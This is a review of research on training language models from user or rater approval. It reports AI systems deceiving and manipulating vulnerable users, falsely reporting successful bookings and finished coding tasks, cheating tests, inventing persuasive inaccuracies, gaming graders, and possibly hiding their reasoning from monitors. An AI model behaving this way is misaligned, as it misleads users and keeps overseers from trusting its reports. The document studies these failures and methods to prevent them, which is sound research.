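Williams and colleagues tested whether a model trained on user approval would learn to mislead users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from its own conversations. Other language models played the users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward by writing their instructions.

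| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to take drugs, steal or use violence | Support for the desire | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To report a successful booking, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
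| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The starting model behaved well, apart from some of its advice about harmful activities. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

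Real users would not all reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made only some users "gameable" in the therapy-like conversations. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, the model gave opposite kinds of reply. It still targeted gameable users when the researchers removed the explicit hints about gullibility.

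This makes the behaviour hard to detect. A developer who samples a hundred conversations would see about two with gameable users. The trained models also scored about the same as the original on most standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and with 2% gameable users there was no difference.

Two attempted remedies did little good or backfired. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model still encouraged harmful behaviour, but its scores on the standard tests improved, which would have falsely reassured a developer.

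They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect this subtler steering. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the trained model learned the same habits from the borderline cases that remained.

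The booking task gives much better evidence than the 2024 experiment with paid raters that a model withheld information it had, because the tool's error message was in the model's input and the model still told the user that the booking had succeeded. The evidence that the model planned to deceive users is weaker. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it sometimes described manipulating the user, nearly always for the user's supposed benefit. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. Williams and colleagues think the training taught the model to justify whatever earned approval, which they call "motivated reasoning".

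No real people took part in the experiment, so nobody was deceived. It shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues argued that their results were more credible because of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which tested people. Carroll, one of Williams's co-authors, later co-wrote a critique of that experiment, so this support is weaker than it looked in 2024.

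### A shop assistant that says yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined a more ordinary conflict between pleasing users and informing them. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. Their main test was set in an online shop, where a customer asks the assistant which products have a feature they need. The assistant sees a table of each product's features, but the customer sees at most the prices.

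The models came from *RLHS*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers. In that study, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the more satisfying conversation from each pair, so the approval used in training was also simulated.

Liang and colleagues compared what the assistant claimed about the cheapest product in each scenario with what the table showed. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

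| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Table doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three kinds of case were equally common in the test, so when the assistant said that the product had the feature, the table supported the claim 73% of the time before training ($87.5/120.2$) and 39% of the time afterwards ($97.8/250.2$).

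The assistant had the correct information when it made these claims, so this too looks like withheld knowledge. As a further check, the researchers asked the model directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They defined a "Bullshit Index" as

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between this belief and what the assistant told the customer. An honest model has an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model could still read the table about as well as before, but its answers to customers depended on it less. The probability of a single word is a rough measure of belief, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

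They also counted four kinds of misleading language, in the shop and in two broader sets of questions.

| Kind | Meaning | Rise in the shop | Rise across 100 assistant roles | Rise on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids commitment | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
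| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Over the same training in the shop, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one. After training, it recommended a third, the cheapest, saying it "may meet your requirement" without mentioning that the table didn't specify its filter. Paltering of this kind also became more harmful, and after training it lowered the value of the eventual purchase more than any of the other three forms did.

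An OpenAI model, o3-mini, counted the four kinds. To check its counts, the researchers had 1,200 people look for the same four kinds in a sample of replies. These people barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of people agreed. In another test, 300 people mostly accepted the model's verdicts after reading its reasons, but the reasons probably swayed them. The exact rises in rhetoric and weasel words therefore mean little. The false claims about product features are much firmer evidence, because anyone can check them against the table.

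*RLHS* includes a test showing that real customers can be fooled, which the evidence above does not show. In it, 200 people shopped for a product with a required feature. Half used an assistant trained on immediate satisfaction. This group rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the rating fell to 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and 64% regretted their decision. The other half used an assistant trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning the outcome. In that group, 23% regretted their decision, and the average rating hardly changed.

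Real people were misled, though the shop was imaginary and no money was at stake. The gap of 41 points is also good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, since both assistants started from the same model. But no participants shopped with the starting model, so we can't tell from this test how much regret the training added. The automated results suggest that it added a lot. Both assistants were trained with direct preference optimization, the milder method used for the open models in the research on sycophancy, so even a mild method can evidently do considerable damage when the judge consistently rewards good news.

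### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Their reward model predicted whether a reply would receive a heart. They combined it with two other reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness as judged by paid annotators. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

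| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

This is the clearest comparison of the two kinds of approval on a live product. The helpfulness score, which predicts what paid annotators would prefer, fell as users' approval rose. Annotators may be out of touch with what users want, which was the team's reason for using hearts, but the changes in the replies don't look like better service. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in the most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations.

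The gain was also small in absolute terms. Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while the change in tone affected the replies to everyone. The test measured reactions, so it can't show whether users believed anything false. There is some reason for concern, because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so training on it would do little to protect accuracy.

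Coding tools get a different kind of signal from their users, with different gaps. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described in 2026 how its Composer model learned from live use. The company had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Both behaviors exploited gaps in the scoring and didn't depend on any user believing something false.

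### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI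 had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This explanation is plausible and fits the Meta results. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would be necessary to measure how much they contributed to the sycophancy. Some of the sycophancy may also have come from earlier stages of training, although *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early finding of sycophancy before any fine-tuning did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

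Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a model on the same raters who trained it, and OpenAI made a version of that mistake. If users' approval helped cause the problem, a trial that measured users' approval was unlikely to reveal it.

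By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI saw from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version over the following day or so. It also promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics are good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

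Real users received these answers, but OpenAI published no measurement of how many came to believe something false. The quick reversal suggests that much of the flattery was easy to spot, at least for people who weren't its target. The episode is good evidence that optimising for users' approval can make a model more agreeable than its developer wants, but only weak evidence that it makes errors harder to detect.

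Friendliness alone is no evidence of either. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a reply sycophantic only if it shifts towards a cue from the user, such as a belief or a self-image, and the shift makes it less truthful or less critical than it should be. By this rule, a chatbot that wishes someone a blessed day is only being warm, while one that confirms an unfounded suspicion because the user seems attached to it is sycophantic.

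### Which conversations users approve of

Simulations can't show whether real users reward replies that mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

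One would expect this if some users reward being misled, but there are other explanations. People who seek confirmation from a chatbot may be generous raters in general, and most of the flagged conversations only had the potential to mislead. The team also found about 50 conversations in which real users seemed to have adopted conspiracy theories or other delusions that Claude had validated, and to have acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most still believed them when the conversation ended. Nobody knows what these users would have believed without the chatbot, or whether training on approval made Claude more likely to reply as it did.

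Even though such conversations are rare, a product with hundreds of millions of users has a great many of them. Williams and colleagues also saw little sign that the targeting of gameable users weakened as their share of all users fell.

### Rewarding changed minds

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, and only indirectly that they believed it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a reward based on changes in belief. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them, and stated their opinions before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model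 selected the one it scored as most persuasive.

With open models, this selection moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but had no clear effect on persuasion. There were larger differences between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed between them, so these differences can't be attributed to user feedback.

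Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and that models that made more claims got more of them wrong. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to use made-up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The false claims look like a by-product of a reward that depends on the quantity of evidence and not on its quality.

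Even as a by-product, inaccuracy can be large. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. This works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

The participants were real people, and their opinions changed. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. But the researchers measured support for policies and did not ask whether participants believed the false claims they had heard, so the number who were deceived is unknown. The persuasion was also deliberate, unlike anything in the GPT-4o update, but the loss of accuracy was unintended.

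## Whether better-equipped raters and automated graders remove the incentive

In most of these experiments, the judges could not check what they approved. Customers couldn't see the product table, and readers had three minutes with a long story. Better-informed judges might remove much of the problem, and accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the full story. A more drastic remedy replaces human judges with a program that rewards only correct answers. This removes the model's incentive to persuade people, but also its incentive to write answers they can understand.

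### Right answers that are harder to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used PPO to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. The model became very good at the problems. Its written solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was still correct.

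The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from the model before this training. They were less accurate and slower with solutions from the model after training, especially on problems it often got wrong, where checking matters most.

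This is close to what research on approval training usually lacks, a comparison model trained further with no approval in the reward. Its outputs also became harder to judge, so some of the rise in raters' mistakes after approval training may come from strong optimization of any kind.

But harder to judge isn't the same as more convincing. When half the solutions are right, human accuracy depends equally on two kinds of mistake:

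$$\text{accuracy}=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of wrong solutions accepted}+\text{share of right solutions rejected}\big)$$

Suppose half the solutions are wrong, and people accept 10% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones, so their accuracy is 90%. Accuracy falls to 70% either if they start accepting half of the wrong solutions or if they start rejecting half of the right ones. Someone with 45 seconds to judge a page of rambling might well reject more right solutions. A fall in overall accuracy therefore doesn't establish that people accepted more wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues found they did.

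### A game with a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep the solutions legible while the model improved. Their method adapts a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. The prover is instructed to act either as a helpful prover, which should solve the problem correctly, or as a sneaky prover, which should insert a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

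Real models only approximate the ideal outcome, in which the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions (completeness), and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted (soundness).

Training alternates. At the start of each round, a fresh verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. It writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one role, and the average score of the batch is subtracted from each score, which leaves a relative score $V'$. The reward is

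$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to write incorrect ones. If the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.5 above the average, its reward is 0.5. An incorrect solution with the same score gets −0.5, and a correct solution that scores below the average gets −1. The rule therefore penalizes an unconvincing correct solution more than a mildly convincing incorrect one, which departs from the theory behind the game.

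Kirchner and colleagues chose this method because it worked better than giving a flat penalty to every solution that didn't fit the prover's role. Under the flat penalty, the two provers' solutions stayed easy to tell apart by surface features. The researchers suspect that the verifier could then score solutions by style without learning to check the mathematics.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. A solution from late in the initial round adds 45 and 90 and gets 110. A solution from three rounds later calculates how much paint two flatmates need to cover 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It sets up every step correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays \$100 instead of \$75.

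The game's results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

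### What the game did for people

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems. No people took part in the training, so legibility to a small model carried over to people. This is the best evidence that a reward can make outputs both easier to check and more often correct.

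With the sneaky prover, human accuracy started fairly high and fell over the rounds. The evidence for this is much weaker, since it comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the design potentially flawed because practice or fatigue could have affected the judgments. Practice should have improved the contractors' accuracy, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue might. The sneaky prover also had instructions to mislead, so this is intended sophistry in the terms of the 2024 experiment.

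The same pilot also tested a set-up closer to ordinary RLHF, which rewarded a single prover only for a high score from the verifier. In each round the prover exploited the verifier until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, and the next verifier learned from those exploits. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. Although the pilot's flaws apply here too, the result suggests that fixing a reward model's known weaknesses is not enough to make outputs legible to people.

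All of these results come from a single set of fairly easy problems with known answers. The method needs those answers to train the verifier and to decide which solutions fit which role, so it can't be applied directly to questions nobody can settle.

### The price of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% and 80%. This loss of accuracy is known as the "legibility tax". At those rates, the helpful prover gets about 40 answers in 100 wrong and the other model about 20, so people accept fewer wrong answers from the helpful prover only if they accept its errors less than half as often as the other model's.

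Kirchner and colleagues thought it might be possible to train for legibility without losing accuracy. Their prover used the same text to work out an answer and to explain it, and training that text to be readable may have made it less useful for reasoning. Kim and Lee used separate models for the two jobs. They trained a solver only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrote the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, and had to keep the same answer. A sneaky translator received the correct answer and tried to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

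The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, and the tax nearly disappeared. A single prover trained in roughly the older way reached only 22.3%, but this comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. The single prover lost far more accuracy here than in the original experiment, and Kim and Lee note that it had no space to reason before it wrote its proof.

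They did not test the translations on people. The sample outputs became shorter and more structured, which may help a reader find mistakes or may only make the text look tidier.

That uncertainty matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator then had to present a wrong answer. In the idealised game, it is rewarded for fooling the verifier in these cases, as the sneaky translator is. The reward used in training was a compromise. When the solver was wrong, a translation that scored above its batch's average lost more the further above it was, but one that scored below the average lost two points, more than any above-average translation could lose. The translator therefore lost least by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. Separating solving from explaining avoids the loss of accuracy, but it also creates a model trained to explain whatever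 answer it receives.

### Critics and opponents

Another approach keeps the human rater and adds help from a model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries. People had written some of the summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. Raters found this flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% when they could see eight critiques. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

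More than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed. The models could also often detect that an answer was poor without producing a critique that identified the problem, a sign that their critiques left out information they had. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues had trained the models to imitate human critiques, so the gap is not an effect of approval training. But a model that detects a flaw and can't explain it still gives a rater little help.

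McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and a critic based on GPT-4 caught substantially more of them than other contractors did. These reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

The critic also examined ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater did so in only 6%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since only the 24% is limited to answers where the critic reported a problem. Even so, the critic evidently directed people to errors in answers that would otherwise have been approved as training examples.

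The critic also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with the critic produced fewer false alarms than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs. The critic had learned from contractors' ratings of critiques, so it could in principle learn to write convincing false criticisms. Planting the bugs helped prevent this, because a contractor who knows where the bug is can see whether a critique found it.

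McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, which would have been too expensive. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce a better model, but noted that this might not hold because critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

Debate gives the judge two opposed advocates. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate when they heard only one adviser, but that judges in debates tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Pressure to persuade can therefore favour the truth if someone equally persuasive has a reason to attack the lie. But in an earlier experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, debates between people did not help judges who were short of time. Khan and colleagues' judges also knew which quotations were genuine, which people judging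 real disputes rarely know.

### Judging after the outcome

A rater who can't assess advice when it is given may be able to assess it after seeing the consequences. *RLHS*, the study in which customers less often regretted trusting the shop assistant, gives an argument for this. A customer who rates the assistant immediately is rating a prediction about the product, which the assistant can make too favorable. If the customer rates the assistant after a simulated purchase, exaggeration no longer helps, because nothing the assistant said can change what the product does. This holds even if the simulation is imperfect, although a consistent error in it could still reward bad advice.

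In the test with 200 people, the two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. The researchers also scored each customer's choice: −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. Customers of the assistant trained with hindsight averaged 0.43. The other assistant's customers averaged −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing.

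The training also affected answers to questions unrelated to shopping. On a group of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

A shop suits this method because a product either has the feature or doesn't, and the customer soon finds out. Hindsight helps much less when the outcome stays hidden. Someone who reads a one-sided essay may never discover what it left out. A rater who sees only a clean log, even after the fact, is in the same position as the raters Lang and colleagues analysed.

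### Telling the model how good its judge is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) left the flawed feedback unchanged and told the model about the flaws. Each training example included a description of its evaluator. After training, they described a better evaluator than any the model had encountered and hoped the model would behave accordingly.

In their main test of sycophancy, a small model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned $s$ points, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the user was right, agreeing earned at least 1 point and disagreeing earned nothing. If $s$ averages 1, a model that doesn't know $s$ loses nothing on average by always agreeing. A model that sees a label for $s$ can learn to be honest when $s$ is below 1.

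After training, the researchers set the label to zero suggestibility, a value the model had never seen. Wrongful agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. In six of the nine runs the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. If wrongful agreement remained near 48% in those three, it averaged about 8% in the other six.

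The model had been rewarded for honesty whenever the label was low, so it only had to extend an existing pattern. The problem is harder when every available judge makes the same mistake. A test on political articles was closer to that case, because all of the training articles were slanted one way or the other and labelled accordingly. When asked for unbiased writing, the model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for one trained without them. But the original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time with the same instruction. The labels removed only part of the bias from the slanted articles, and developers can write such labels only for flaws they already know about.

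### What still depends on human judgment

Developers now do much of their training without human ratings. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon in unusual detail. A model with 106 billion parameters first learns to imitate nine million examples. It then goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming, instruction following and several kinds of tool use, and finally through RLHF.

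The order of the training stages depends mainly on how easily a model can exploit each reward. Mathematics and programming come early because programs can check the results fairly reliably. RLHF rewards answers that a judge prefers on open-ended tasks, and the team considered it the stage with a real risk of reward hacking. Putting it last limits how long the model trains on such a reward. The team also used an automated judge to train the model to follow instructions, but saw no serious hacking there, which they attributed to the task being close to what the model could already do.

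The team commissioned no new human annotation, but human judgment still entered indirectly through public data that people had written or selected. Many of those examples came from other models that may have been trained on human preferences. The preference stage raised the model's win rate on a comparison benchmark from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing.

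This is one recipe, and the largest companies may use quite different proportions. But the division of labour makes sense, because programs can grade checkable answers, leaving preferences to guide training on the open-ended answers where convincing errors are hardest to detect.

### How models exploit automated graders

Automated graders also have weaknesses that models learn to exploit during training. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers gave high scores to a prover that was usually wrong. Larger verifiers were harder to mislead. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps.

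Models also exploit programs that run tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures for two models released earlier that year. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed. They do show that a user can receive a false report even when the grader is fully automated.

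A program that detects the tests and returns stored answers passes them, but a programmer who reads the code may notice at once. A false claim to have finished can mislead anyone who doesn't check. The incentive is the same in both cases, since the grader rewards something other than the finished work, but only the false claim is the kind of convincing error that the early predictions described.

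A developer could try to catch cheating by having a grader read the model's written reasoning as well. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on written reasoning may encourage a model to hide its intentions.

### Tasks that neither people nor programs grade well

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, worry most about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in a consistent direction. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what makes it a bus, but people do it reliably. Another fuzzy task is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe, and people may well get that wrong.

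Their example is a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They assume the agents have no hidden aims. The agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly mistaken, because training on human approval doesn't remove the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. They can also produce more work than anyone has time to read.

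The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the studies' errors are independent. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and makes them all wrong, that chance is at least one in ten. A reader could not tell from any single study which case applies. Agents that share their training are likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review them.

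In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research the correction may come too late, because the mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous system is in use.

One of them is Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018. They still consider debate and similar methods among the leading options, but say existing versions don't deal adequately with evidence whose errors are related. These methods divide a hard judgment into smaller ones, and some of those, such as how much a given experiment matters, may be just as contentious. The alternative is to train models on questions people can grade and hope that good judgment carries over to questions they can't, but nobody can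 confirm that it does without some way to grade those questions too.

This argument is about research that AI agents mostly don't yet do alone, and it rests on few measurements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest collecting more, using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Non-experts would assess the work with the help of debate or critiques, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. This could identify methods that bring non-experts' judgments close to those of experts, but any mistake the experts share would count as the right answer.
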